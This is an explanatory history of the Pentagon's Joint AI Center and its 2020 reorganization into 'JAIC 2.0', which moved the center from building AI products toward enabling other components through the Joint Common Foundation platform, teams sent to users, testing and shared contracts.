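# JAIC 2.0: how the Pentagon's Joint AI Center moved from building products to helping others adopt AI

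## What was the Joint AI Center, and what had it built by early 2020?

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the central AI office of the US Department of Defense from June 2018 until 2022, when a larger office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, absorbed it. Its job was to get AI into use across a department of about two million people. Most of them work in the military services, the combatant commands that direct operations, and the defense agencies. The department calls these parts "components", and they buy and run much of their own technology. In its first two years the JAIC concentrated on products, meaning AI applications that it developed, or paid others to develop, and then handed to a military user. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, describes a later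 shift toward giving other organizations technical services, help with contracts, and advice. The center called its reorganization JAIC 2.0, a label it first used for a realignment in March 2020.

### Why the department created it

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, established the JAIC in a memorandum of June 27, 2018. Its "overarching goal", as quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), was to speed up the delivery of AI, widen its effect across the department and synchronize existing AI work. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that in October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from business, universities and nonprofits, had proposed a central, well-funded AI organization. The board envisioned applied research, but Patrick Shanahan wanted working systems in the field soon and left the development of new AI technology with the under secretary for research and engineering.

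Rivalry with China was one reason for creating the center. In Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), Larry Lewis of CNA, a defense research organization, compared China's approach to AI with the American moon program. He also gave a more practical reason, saying that the department did not keep all the surveillance data it collected and that much of what it kept was in formats machine learning could not easily use. Common data and tools would spare each service from solving that problem alone. Nobody fully understood the department's existing AI work, either. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, told senators in March 2019 that he thought the department had 511 projects with AI as their main focus in fiscal 2018, but that the question was whether they served a common end. His testimony appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's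 *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

The JAIC took much of its method from Project Maven, a program that uses machine learning to find and classify objects in drone video. The Defense Department began Maven in April 2017, with the under secretary for intelligence in charge. Its first task was to help analysts in the campaign against the Islamic State. The memo that created it, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), called for 90-day sprints to put algorithms into existing military programs.

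Jack Shanahan had directed Maven for two years before he took over the JAIC. He told the senators that Maven had left the JAIC a first set of data and tools, along with templates for contracting and testing. The 2018 memo named Maven as the JAIC's first project, just as Google was pulling out of its Maven contract because employees objected that the work could help target drone strikes. But Maven stayed with the intelligence office rather than moving to the JAIC, and GAO still placed it there in 2022.

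The memo put the JAIC under Dana Deasy, the department's Chief Information Officer. That made some sense because the JAIC needed shared computing, and Jack Shanahan described AI and the department's move to cloud services as "mutually dependent undertakings". But the arrangement gave the JAIC little power over anyone else's projects. Components had to coordinate with the Chief Information Officer only on AI initiatives above $15 million a year. Even then, the JAIC would not control the work or the money, and in March 2019 Shanahan conceded that the coordination was "not fully in place yet".

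### From a user's need to a product

The JAIC organized its product work into mission initiatives, each a team that built AI for one area of need. In 2019 it divided these into two types. National mission initiatives dealt with problems that several services shared. The JAIC usually led them, with teams of its own staff and specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the department. In component mission initiatives, a service or command ran its own project and the JAIC helped with funding, software tools and advice. This support was much like what later became the center's main work. But the JAIC started with national initiatives because Jack Shanahan wanted early successes that would persuade the rest of the department. He also expected each project to leave behind data and tools for a shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation.

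By May 2020, JAIC had six initiatives: joint warfighting, warfighter health, business processes, information warfare, logistics, and threat reduction and protection. JAIC's *Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a briefing from that month, describes how the health team took an idea from a user's need to a finished product, and how many ideas had reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Work needed to get there | Number, May 2020 |
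|---|---|---|
| Lead | A user's need or academic research comes in | 25 |
| Qualified opportunity | The team reviews the data, the likely value and whether AI could help | 10 |
| Product requirement document | The team specifies what the AI must do | 7, plus 3 "light" versions |
| Signed agreement | The future user commits; both sides settle cost and schedule | 4 |
| Funded development project | The JAIC plans the purchase and finds a contract | 7 |
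| Ready product | Developers build and test the software | 2, both prototypes |
| Transitioned product | The user integrates, tests and adopts it | No figure |

These figures cover only the health initiative, one of six. They also describe a single point in time, when some of the 25 leads may have been only weeks old, so two out of 25 is not a success rate. Oddly, seven projects had funding but only four agreements had been signed. Perhaps one agreement covered several products, or perhaps the JAIC paid for development before a user had committed to taking the result. The second would be more worrying, because a tool without a committed user might never be used.

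The missing figure for transitioned products does not mean there were none, but the health team's success story in the briefing was a tool for analyzing health records that it had developed and demonstrated but not yet piloted. The team was already citing initial estimates that its work on health records and disability decisions would save $7.5 billion over the department's multiyear spending plan. It was also working on a dashboard for suicide prevention, an augmented-reality microscope to help pathologists, and models to support treatment at the point of injury.

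### Wildfire maps and helicopter engines

Two products outside health were further along. In 2018 the JAIC hired CrowdAI, its first outside AI supplier, to map wildfires. According to a September 2019 JAIC article, firefighters in California often received new maps only once or twice a day, and each could be eight or more hours old when it arrived. CrowdAI's system, FireNet, used video from a drone that the California Air National Guard flew over the fire. Software matched each frame to a position on the ground, a neural network marked the burning areas, and the system stitched these into a map for the state fire agency, CAL FIRE.

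Freethink's *Predator drones are using AI to create faster fire maps*, citing WIRED, reported that mapping took 30 minutes or less with AI, compared with three to six hours for manual review. These figures don't measure the maps' accuracy. CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022), which promotes the company's own product, says the Guard and CAL FIRE used the system continuously through the 2021 fire season. It also says Congress removed disaster response from the JAIC's work in 2020. If so, the product remained in use after the JAIC's role in it had ended.

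The helicopter project was more typical of what the JAIC wanted to do, and harder. Its user was the Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which flies a version of the H-60 Black Hawk. Slusser, a maintenance officer in the Army's special operations aviation command, explains how the project began in *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment*. The regiment had collected its maintenance data in one place since 2011, and the data showed that one engine was the leading cause of cost, mission problems and maintenance work in that fleet. The JAIC chose to start with hot starts, in which the engine overheats as it starts up. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2021) explained that this overheating can be an early sign that an engine will fail within a few flight hours.

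Those researchers trained a model on the regiment's flight recorder data to predict the probability of a hot start, and delivered it as a Python script. The regiment's programmers then packaged the script to run on their network. They also built a laptop kit so that crews far from a good connection could download an aircraft's data and see the predictions on the spot.

Accounts differ on how much the regiment then used the model. JAIC's *Mission Ready* (July 2020) reported that the regiment was using it to plan maintenance and to keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions. *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* (Vergun, 2020) reported a speech that September in which Deasy also described the model as in use. Slusser, who was closer to the work, wrote that the regiment was still trying to make it operational. The regiment did receive the model, but its use was probably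 early and partial.

Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020) reported that, in a May 7, 2020 notice seeking a partner on H-60 engines, the JAIC listed three difficulties: gaps and errors in historical aircraft data, trouble applying models trained on old records to live data, and the problem of giving maintainers results they could trust. Slusser called the first of these "dirty data". Mechanics had logged many faults under generic or wrong codes, and the regiment had to write a separate language-processing tool to correct them. It could do so because it had data engineers and software developers on site. A unit without such people would have had little use for a Python script, and the need for them seems to me the main limit on the project as a model for the rest of the department.

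The JAIC could also move fast when a commander had an urgent need. It built a dashboard for US Northern Command that helped National Guard teams anticipate supply shortages and panic buying during a national emergency. According to Deasy, the dashboard went from concept to code in weeks.

### Budget and staff

GAO put the JAIC's budget at $89 million in fiscal 2019, $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. The JAIC's May 2020 briefing gave a matching rounded figure of $243 million for 2020, of which $184 million was for research, development and testing. Deasy put the 2020 budget at $268 million, and it is unclear why his figure was about $25 million higher. The JAIC's budget was equal to about three cents for every $100 in the department's $705 billion budget.

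The center grew from four government employees in June 2018 to 75 in spring 2020 (59 civilians and 16 military personnel), with plans for 158 in fiscal 2021. Another slide in the same briefing lists "150 People", which may include contractors.

### What RAND found in 2019

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress required a study of the department's AI work. Jack Shanahan asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, to carry it out in December 2018, and the JAIC sponsored the work. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) assessed how well placed the department was to build or buy AI, test it, put it into use and maintain it at scale. The researchers interviewed 59 people in the department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They also conducted six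 historical case studies and a review of AI spending that the department did not make public.

They assessed six dimensions:

- organization, which covers strategy, structure and resources
- advancement, which covers research, prototypes and testing
- adoption, from purchase through to long-term use
- innovation, including the ability to bring in ideas from outside
- data
- talent

They judged the department "significantly challenged" on all six. The trade publication C4ISRNET was blunter, titling a 2019 article *The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI*.

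Tarraf and colleagues concluded that the department had withheld three things the JAIC needed: visibility, authority, and a long-term commitment of resources. People inside and outside the department did not know what the JAIC was for, and the researchers suspected that its leaders had not settled the question either. The JAIC could catalogue AI projects, but it could not direct spending or stop a project that conflicted with the department's strategy. The researchers said they had no basis for judging whether the JAIC had enough money, but they objected that its resources were uncertain beyond the near term. They also wanted the JAIC to write a five-year plan with measures of success, which it did not have.

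RAND's central recommendation was to strengthen the JAIC, and Breaking Defense (2019) cautioned that the JAIC's director, Jack Shanahan, had hired the researchers who made it. The caution is fair, but RAND's finding on the JAIC's authority doesn't depend on trusting RAND, because the founding memo only called for components to coordinate. Yet Shanahan had told the Senate in March 2019 that he had the authorities he needed, though he reserved the right to argue otherwise in a year. The case for more power rests on judgment, so the sponsor's interest matters more there. One option was to give the JAIC legal authority over the services' AI budgets and personnel, which would have required an act of Congress. The other was a council of the services' AI chiefs, which the JAIC director would chair but not control.

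In a later summary of the study, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) expected only office-type applications, such as health records, to be in large-scale use within five years. They expected most AI that supports missions, such as Maven's video analysis, to take five to ten years, and most AI in weapon systems to take more than ten.

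RAND's interviewees disagreed about what the JAIC should become. Some wanted a central store of information and good practice. Others wanted a center of excellence with a few defined jobs, such as building the shared platform and setting testing standards. Still others wanted a body that reported directly to the secretary or deputy secretary. Comments from industry also implied that a successful central AI office eventually becomes unnecessary, as the rest of the organization learns to do the work. Tarraf and colleagues thought the JAIC would need at least ten years to reach that point.

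## When did JAIC 2.0 begin, what changed, and why?

RAND's interviewees had not agreed on what the JAIC should become, and during 2020 the center's leaders also gave different answers, all under the name JAIC 2.0. Press accounts usually date the change to November of that year. Federal News Network reported that Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, the new director, announced it that month, and FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0, DOD still needs to move faster* counted from the same month. But the JAIC's May 2020 briefing lists "March 2020: JAIC 2.0 – Realignment" as a milestone. Groen did not become director until October 1, according to the JAIC's official biography, *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*.

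### March 2020: products to use again

Jack Shanahan was still director in March, but much of the thinking behind JAIC 2.0 seems to have come from Nand Mulchandani, the chief technology officer, who had joined in 2019 after 26 years in Silicon Valley. Defense Daily's *JAIC’s Chief Technology Officer To Serve As Acting Director* quotes Shanahan's later remark that Mulchandani had "transformed the organization from the moment he showed up".

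Mulchandani explained the reorganization to VentureBeat in May 2020. A couple of months earlier, the whole center had held an offsite meeting where staff discussed the JAIC's business model. Mulchandani took two models from industry. Venture capital, which invests in early-stage technology, guided how the JAIC chose its projects. The second model was business software sales, in which companies track many potential customers, sort them, and work with the promising ones until they commit. The health team appears to have followed this sales model in moving from "leads" to signed agreements.

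The reorganization divided the work between a missions team and a product team. Colonels who knew what military users needed ran the missions, and Mulchandani called their team "our enterprise sales team". Product managers on the product team turned those needs into specifications and worked with engineers to build the software. Mulchandani said no other organization in the Pentagon had product managers.

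His example of the new method was Project Salus, the supply dashboard for Northern Command. It used 40 models to predict supply chain trends during the Covid-19 pandemic. The first version puzzled officers because it seemed unfinished, and Mulchandani had to explain that this was what a team could typically produce in seven or eight days. The developers then improved it with the users' help and had a working prototype within two months.

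The May briefing has a slide titled "JAIC 2.0: AI Business Model". Under this model, every deliverable was to be "a repeatable product". The missions team was to find patterns in customers' needs and create common solutions, and the product team was to develop "AI platforms, not apps". "Platforms" probably meant products general enough for several users, rather than the Joint Common Foundation, where other organizations would develop their own AI. For example, a model that predicts hot starts in one regiment's engines would be an app, while software that could learn from many fleets' maintenance records would be a platform. The JAIC would still build the products itself, but it hoped to reach more of the department by reusing them.

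### June to September 2020: joint warfighting first

Mulchandani became acting director on June 1, although Shanahan did not formally retire until August. At a July 8 press briefing, Mulchandani presented JAIC 2.0 as a refined business model with joint warfighting as its top priority, according to Defense Daily's *DoD’s Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For ‘JAIC 2.0’*. Joint warfighting here meant AI to help the military services fight together. In an interview summarized in ExecutiveGov's *Nand Mulchandani on JAIC’s Joint Warfighting Mission Initiative*, he had called predictive maintenance and disaster relief "starter AI projects" whose algorithms "were not that hard". Joint warfighting was the hardest problem the department could give the JAIC.

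Mulchandani inherited this priority from Shanahan. Defense Daily's *JAIC Director Places Battlefield AI As Top Priority* reported that Shanahan had already put warfighting first for the coming year, after the JAIC awarded its largest contract to date. The contract was a five-year task order, worth up to $800 million, for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. FedScoop's *The vast majority of JAIC’s money is going toward warfighting* (2020) dated the award to April and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020) dated it to June, but June must be wrong because VentureBeat had asked Mulchandani about the award in May.

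The $800 million was a ceiling. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $160 million a year, about two-thirds of the JAIC's 2020 budget of $243 million. Either the JAIC expected a much larger budget or it did not expect to reach the ceiling. It may have expected a larger budget, since Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, said in a September speech reported by Vergun that the department planned to spend about $1.6 billion over the next few years, apparently on the JAIC. Mulchandani told VentureBeat that the JAIC was not relying on Booz Allen to build all the AI. The firm's main job was to bring together the best technology from elsewhere and make it work on military equipment such as drones.

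Mulchandani also said that the JAIC was spending more on joint warfighting in fiscal 2020 than on its five other mission initiatives combined. FedScoop's headline overstates this, since Mulchandani gave no dollar figures and his comparison would be true even if joint warfighting received just over half of the money for initiatives.

One of the new projects was the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which the JAIC was developing with an Army program office and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. Breaking Defense reported Mulchandani as saying that people who coordinate artillery and air support may have 10 to 15 chat windows moving on their screens at once. The assistant uses natural language processing, which extracts information from ordinary text, to condense the messages and pick out the important ones. A human operator stays in control.

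Mulchandani had made the products harder and more military, but the JAIC and its contractors would still build them. The idea that others should do more for themselves appeared before Groen arrived, however. *Defense Department Official Says 'Victory Garden' Approach Could Aid AI Effort* (Lopez, 2020) reported that on September 10 Mulchandani compared AI to the victory gardens Americans planted during the Second World War. He asked people across the department to look for tasks in their own work that automation or prediction could improve. On the same day, Deasy presented the Joint Common Foundation as the answer to the department's "scaling challenge".

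### November 2020: helping others build

Groen, a Marine officer, came from the National Security Agency, where he had been deputy chief of computer network operations. He set out his plans on November 6 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said the JAIC had been "about products" in its early days and would now "lean a little bit further" toward "broad enablement", according to National Defense Magazine's *JUST IN* (2020). It would provide other organizations with the platform, testing, training and contracting help they needed to develop AI. Groen wanted to reach organizations that had barely started as well as advanced ones, because some parts of the department "haven't even thought it through yet".

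He made the point again at a Pentagon briefing on November 24, saying the JAIC would be "more 'problem pull' than 'product push'", as Lopez reported in *Artificial Intelligence Enablers Seek Out Problems to Solve* (2020). In problem pull, developers start with a user's problem, whereas in product push they build something first and then look for a user. The solution to the user's problem might be a JAIC product, an existing tool, or help for the user's own developers.

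Groen's contrast was rather unfair to the earlier JAIC. *C4ISRNET's Pentagon’s artificial intelligence hub shifts its approach to now seek out problems (2020)* quotes him as saying that JAIC 1.0 "built technologies and then tried to find a market for them". But both the Northern Command dashboard and the helicopter project began with a user's problem, and the March reorganization had also given the missions team the job of understanding users. His description fits some of the health work better, since a lead could come from academic research as well as from a user.

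The stated mission didn't change much either. In May 2020 it was to accelerate the department's adoption and integration of AI, and the JAIC's vision was to "Transform the DoD through AI". Groen used nearly the same words in November. One of the JAIC's core objectives in May was a common foundation for "decentralized development and experimentation", which is close to a definition of enablement.

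Groen gave the platform higher priority. The JAIC had treated it as one of several things it was building, but now the whole center's success depended on what other people built with it. Groen's official job description also reflected the change. On a JAIC web page archived in January 2021, it included the "empowerment and unification of bottom-up AI development".

The JAIC kept making products. FedScoop's *‘JAIC 2.0’ moves away from building products* quotes Groen as saying, "We will continue to do products", although its headline suggests otherwise. He repeated the commitment at both of his later appearances that month. According to Federal News Network, he wanted a balance between cutting-edge work with experienced partners and help for organizations new to AI.

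Later descriptions of the change also varied. *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them* (Federal News Network, November 2021) described enablement as a third phase, after one of building and one of faster adoption, though it noted that Groen had not officially called it that.

### The organization before and after

The May 2020 briefing includes an organization chart, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *JAIC 2.0 Organization* (2021) shows the structure in September 2021, when Groen had been in charge for almost a year.

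| Work | Place in May 2020 | Place in September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with military users | Missions | Missions Directorate |
| Data science and AI | Products | Capability Development Directorate |
| Shared platform | Products, as the Joint Common Foundation | Capability Development Directorate, as "Infrastructure & Platform" |
| Testing and evaluation | Products | Director's front office |
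| Responsible AI | No separate unit | Director's front office |
| Budget and purchasing | Programs, Budget & Acquisition | Plans, Budget, Acquisitions Directorate |
| Strategy and policy | Strategy & Policy | Strategy and Policy Directorate |

The Missions branch survived almost intact. Its six initiatives became five areas of work, largely because health and business processes merged. Joint warfighting became "Joint C2, Maneuver, Fires", which covers command and control, the movement of forces, and firepower. In May 2020 the branch already had a "Missions Engagement" unit that went out to meet users, and Groen later gave it a broader task. C4ISRNET reported that he was "realigning our missions force" to help people find solutions in their own data. The team could do this even if the JAIC never built anything for those users.

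The new directorate for capability development dropped the name "Products" but kept the data scientists and the platform together. The bigger change was that testing moved out of the branch that built the software, which gave the testers some distance from the developers whose work they checked. The move also made sense for a center that planned to help other organizations test their AI. Responsible AI, the work of making sure that systems follow the department's ethical principles, predated its place on the organization chart. Breaking Defense had reported in July 2020 that the JAIC had an ethics team headed by a professional ethicist.

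An organization chart is weak evidence of how people spent their time. The JAIC could have moved a good deal of effort from products to services with little change to its chart, or renamed a branch without changing the branch's work.

### How good were the reasons?

Groen's main complaint was that the early projects were too small to transform the department. By his count, the JAIC had developed more than 30 AI products in a year to a year and a half, Federal News Network reported. At a joint appearance on November 18, Groen said the center had discovered "pretty quickly" that many small projects would not be enough (Cronk, 2020, *Joint AI Center Has Substantially Grown To Aid The Warfighter*).

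It was too early to judge JAIC's products by whether they had transformed anything. Two months earlier, in the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020), officials had described the products as being in prototype, in testing or in production. RAND had expected most AI that supports military missions to need five to ten years to reach large-scale use. Deasy explained at the November 18 event that the projects also had a more modest purpose, which was to show that a new center was nimble and had talent. Groen's argument is stronger as a claim about the future, that another 30 projects of the same kind would still not add up to a transformation. The helicopter project supports that claim, since somebody would have to repeat much of the regiment's own engineering at the next unit.

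Officials also argued that the components were wasting effort by building the same things separately. Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, a JAIC spokesman, said the Joint Common Foundation would "reduce development redundancy". Groen complained that the department organized itself into "stovepipes" by service, function and region, and that "stovepipes don't scale". He suggested that one program might be able to use another's training data or adapt its algorithms to a similar problem.

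The argument is plausible, since two teams could easily build the same tool without knowing it. But neither official put a figure on the duplication in these remarks, so it is hard to tell whether it was a serious cost or mainly an irritation. A common platform also saves money only if the services use it in place of their own, and the JAIC had no power to make them switch. If they kept their own platforms as well, the department would have one more to pay for.

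The JAIC was also small. It had 0.03% of the department's money and, according to a slide in the May 2020 briefing, 150 people to the department's 2.1 million, or one for every 14,000. Counting only the JAIC's 75 government employees, the ratio was one for every 28,000.

These ratios show that the JAIC could not build AI for everyone, but Deasy said on November 18 that it "could never do all of the AI initiatives" and that this had never been its purpose. The ratios do not show that products were a poor use of 150 people, because copying software costs little and a small team with one good tool could in principle serve a whole fleet. The JAIC had used the same slide to argue for delivering products, along with creating platforms and working with industry.

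Most of the department's people and money have nothing to do with AI, so it is more useful to compare the JAIC with the department's other AI work than with the whole department. Thirty products would be about 6% of Shanahan's figure of 511 AI projects for fiscal 2018. The two counts come from different years and may define a project differently, but they suggest that most of the department's AI would come from outside the JAIC whatever it did. If so, slightly improving those other projects could matter more than building a few extra products.

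That is a decent argument for enablement, but advice takes staff time just as products do, and a team helping one command sort out its data cannot help another at the same time. Many developers can use a platform at once, so the JAIC's small size was a much better reason to build the Joint Common Foundation than to offer hands-on help.

### A more senior boss

Enablement also depended on the services sharing data and accepting help from a center that could not give them orders and whose director reported to the Chief Information Officer. Congress changed that reporting line in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* describes the change as a move from the Chief Information Officer to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official.

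U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) required the JAIC's director to report to the deputy secretary of defense "without intervening authority" for two years. The deputy secretary could extend the arrangement by notifying the congressional defense committees at least 30 days before the two years ended. A House subcommittee had proposed the change in an earlier draft. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense* reported that the aim was to raise the JAIC's profile as its influence spread through the military.

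Another part of the same section may have mattered more to an organization that wanted to help others. It gave the secretary of defense 180 days to issue regulations that would let the JAIC's director find, access, share and reuse the services' data and models. The section did not give the director control over the services' AI budgets, the stronger power that RAND had considered. Congress also still wanted products, and required the department's activities to include "directly delivering artificial intelligence capabilities" to the armed forces and other components.

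A year later, the Department of Defense's *DoD CIO Organization* (2022), a chart updated on January 3, 2022, still included Groen as director of the JAIC. The JAIC had evidently kept some connection to the Chief Information Officer. The department may still have been following the law, since an organization can depend on an office for administration or coordinate with it without taking its orders.

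## How were the Joint Common Foundation and the other services meant to work?

Before the Joint Common Foundation, a team that wanted to develop AI for the military generally had to set up its own computing, gather its own data and get its own security approval. GAO described every program in the department as building its infrastructure from scratch. In a separate audit of AI for weapon systems (February 2022), GAO reported that officials complained that components worked in isolation, which kept them from sharing data and tools. The JAIC began building the foundation in 2019 as a cloud platform where any component could develop AI, which one official called an "AI sandbox".

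### An imaginary project on the platform

Suppose a Navy repair unit wants to predict when the pumps on its ships will fail. It has years of maintenance records and two analysts, but no software developers. The steps in this example follow the JAIC's and GAO's descriptions of the platform.

The analysts first register on a web portal. According to JAIC's *Joint Common Foundation (JCF)*, someone from the center then contacts them to work out what they want AI to do and helps them get started. They also need a Common Access Card, the department's identity card for military personnel, civilian employees and eligible contractors.

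Next they bring in the maintenance records. In JAIC's *Developing the Joint Common Foundation*, Denise Hodge, who managed the platform's security, made "secure ingest" one of four parts of the security plan. The data would also be formatted consistently and categorized so that another repair unit could find and reuse it. Somebody would still have to correct mistakes in the records, for example if mechanics had logged pump faults under the wrong codes, as they did with the helicopter engines.

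The analysts can then look through shared data sets, open-source algorithms and commercial tools, and may find a model that another unit trained on a similar fault. Once their project has approval, they get cloud access and the tools to package and secure a finished model. They test the model with a test harness, software that measures its accuracy and other qualities on representative data. By May 2020, JAIC had bought a test harness for its logistics initiative, and it ran on the platform.

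The last step is security approval. A military system needs an "authority to operate", an official's formal decision that the risk of running it is acceptable. A unit that built everything itself would have to submit its servers and software for assessment as well as its model. A unit using the foundation could rely on the platform's approval for most of the servers and software and concentrate on the model. Hodge's team still expected to assess each AI product.

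The model would then have to run on a ship, and the platform did little to make that easier. GAO noted that forces may fight without access to the cloud, and that some existing weapon platforms lack the space and power for more computers. When an Air Force laboratory wanted to install AI on the U-2 spy plane, the program office said there was no processing space. The laboratory's staff inspected the aircraft and found one obsolete computing area they could use.

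### How the JAIC built it

The JAIC developed the platform with Platform One, an Air Force team that provides secure environments for writing software, according to FedScoop's *With $106M contract, JAIC takes major step building central AI platform*. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, also helped with the platform's development environments and listed that work among the achievements of a year-long partnership with the JAIC (GSA, 2020).

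In August 2020 the JAIC and the Defense Information Systems Agency gave the consulting firm Deloitte a task order to expand and run the platform. The order was worth an estimated $106 million over four years, including $31 million in the first. According to JAIC (2020), Deloitte would add commercial and open-source tools, find a quick way to bring in new suppliers, and provide a help desk. It could also set up a marketplace where components shared data and models. Donald Bitner, the platform's strategy chief, hoped for full operational capability on unclassified data "in one year or sooner".

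The platform's funding was modest compared with what the JAIC still spent on products. In fiscal 2021 it committed about $50 million to one of them, Smart Sensor, a prototype that identifies threats in drone video and sends the footage to analysts. The Deloitte order covered only part of the platform's cost, but the comparison suggests that the JAIC's new priorities had not yet replaced the old ones in its budget.

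The JAIC also planned to move the foundation onto JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a department-wide cloud contract reportedly worth $10 billion over ten years. In September 2020, Munoz's *Pentagon fields early version of advanced AI development platform* described the foundation as an early prototype that the JAIC had opened to internal customers and intended to host on JEDI. But the department canceled JEDI on July 6, 2021, saying its requirements had changed and the industry had advanced.

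Groen had announced the platform's initial operating capability in March 2021. He told Breaking Defense (*JAIC's AI Development Platform 'Up And Running'*, 2021) that it could host data and algorithms and had some introductory tools for developers to try and comment on. The tools for secure software development were due "in the coming months". At that point the repair unit could probably have loaded its records and experimented with a model, but not put it into use. The JAIC offered the first version on Amazon's cloud and added Microsoft's in May. Defense Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's Common Development Platform Reaches IOC* reported that the JAIC planned monthly updates on the way to full capability and had surveyed users in February about the tools they wanted.

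### Late, and with few users

The Joint Common Foundation had not reached full operational capability by the end of August 2021, and in March 2022 GAO reported that the milestone still had no estimated date. Officials blamed the pandemic and budget and contracting problems, including the end of JEDI. JEDI's cancellation can explain only part of the delay, because it came eleven months into Bitner's twelve-month timeline and the platform was already running on two other clouds.

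JAIC officials also told GAO that full operational capability was "an evolving concept" in Agile development, a method in which programmers release software in small, frequent updates. That is reasonable for software that keeps changing, but it meant nobody could say what the JAIC had to deliver or by when. The department had planned to finish a roadmap with milestones by August 2021 but had not done so by November.

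The platform could not yet handle classified data, a capability the JAIC planned for 2023. This was a serious gap for a center whose top priority was joint warfighting, since much of the relevant data is presumably classified. Officials also wanted the platform to become "cloud-neutral", so that components could choose among cloud providers.

GAO reported that in July 2021, four months after opening, the foundation had 100 users and seven projects. Even for so new a service, that was a small start, since anyone in the department with an access card could use it. By October, at least 20,000 staff in 42 organizations were using Advana, the department's data analytics platform. The foundation could have come closer to that number, but it could never have matched it, because many more people analyze data than develop AI.

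The JAIC intended use of its tools to be voluntary. Officials told GAO that they wanted to attract components with simple, widely available tools, without stifling expertise that the services already had. The Army, for example, was developing its own AI platform, called Coeus. Perhaps for this reason, the JAIC's goal changed. In August 2020 Col. Sang Han, its infrastructure chief, had talked about everyone "coming together in one place", but by March 2021 Groen was describing a "fabric of platforms" that would exchange data. Connecting separate platforms was more realistic for a center that could not give the services orders, but it meant losing some of the savings expected from a single platform.

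Congress also wanted the foundation to be partly a buying service. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, reproduced in AGORA's *Modification of the joint common foundation program*, required the department to change the program so that components could "more easily contract with leading commercial artificial intelligence companies". The program's objectives now included expert advice on choosing commercial tools, and the act called for wider use of the simpler federal rules for buying commercial products. The foundation would still spare components from building their own computing platforms.

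### Teams sent to users

Groen also wanted to help organizations that had not yet found a use for AI, since a platform would do little for them. The missions team was to form "flyaway teams" that would visit commands and agencies. Groen said the teams would help potential customers "understand their data environment" and see what they had to change before they could use AI (Breaking Defense, 2020).

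The flyaway teams would need to work with the customer's own experts. Breaking Defense (2021) gave the example of an AI system that chooses which aircraft or artillery unit should strike a target. Specialists in fire support would have to explain how people make that choice, and a data scientist would help them draw it as a flow chart. Presumably the chart would show where a prediction could help and what data the prediction would need. It is unclear how many flyaway teams the JAIC sent out or what resulted from their visits.

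A larger effort of the same kind followed in June 2021, when the deputy secretary of defense announced the AI and Data Acceleration initiative for the combatant commands. According to GAO, data teams would first help each command catalog its data, manage it and collect it automatically. Teams of technical experts would then help the command build AI into its daily work. This order made sense, given the trouble bad records had caused the helicopter project.

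The Chief Data Office organized the data teams, and its officials expected to have one at every combatant command by the start of 2022. The JAIC worked on another part of the initiative, a network to connect AI and weapon platforms across the commands. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that the fiscal 2022 defense act provided $57 million for the initiative.

Groen expected the work to produce apps that the JAIC would collect in a searchable repository. He told Federal News Network that most commands "have very similar challenges", so the JAIC could adapt an app made for one to suit the others. This resembled the "repeatable product" of March 2020, but the ideas would come from work inside the commands.

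### Testing and responsible AI

In July 2020, the JAIC's testing staff drafted a framework that set out, in sequence, how to check an AI system's security, resilience and robustness. They also tried to bring ethics into testing. The JAIC said they would design projects from the start to reduce ethical concerns, and would classify a system's possible operating conditions by the ethical questions those conditions raised.

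Later the center began turning the department's ethical principles into requirements that testers could check, but it had no estimated date for finishing. This is hard to do for a principle such as traceability, which requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of how an AI system works and how the department developed it. Testers can measure how often a model is wrong, but it is much less obvious what result would show that its users understand it well enough.

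### Contracts for everyone else

Federal purchasing is slow, and many components had no experience of buying AI. The JAIC therefore arranged agreements with groups of approved suppliers, from which any component could order. Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's testing chief, saw these agreements as a way across the "valley of death", where promising technology fails to move from development into use. In Nextgov's *Pentagon AI Hub Issues $241M Data Readiness Contract* (2021), she said that funding and "a contract vehicle" connected suppliers to the military.

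| Agreement | What a component could order | Suppliers | Planned ceiling | Orders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Talent (2020–2021) | Data scientists, engineers and other experts | 6 | No figure | $8.1 million by October 2021 |
| Test and evaluation (2022) | Test plans, test data, software and independent testing | 79 | $249.5 million | None |
| Data readiness (2022) | Cleaning, labeling, securing and packaging data | 15 | $241 million | One, with $13.9 million committed |

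Edwards (2021), in *DoD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP*, reported that the JAIC expected to award 15 to 25 testing agreements. The JAIC later announced 79 agreements worth up to $15 million each, with 44 going to small businesses and 35 to large ones. A component placing an order would get help from specialists with its requirements and market research, according to CDAO, whose staff took over this work from the JAIC.

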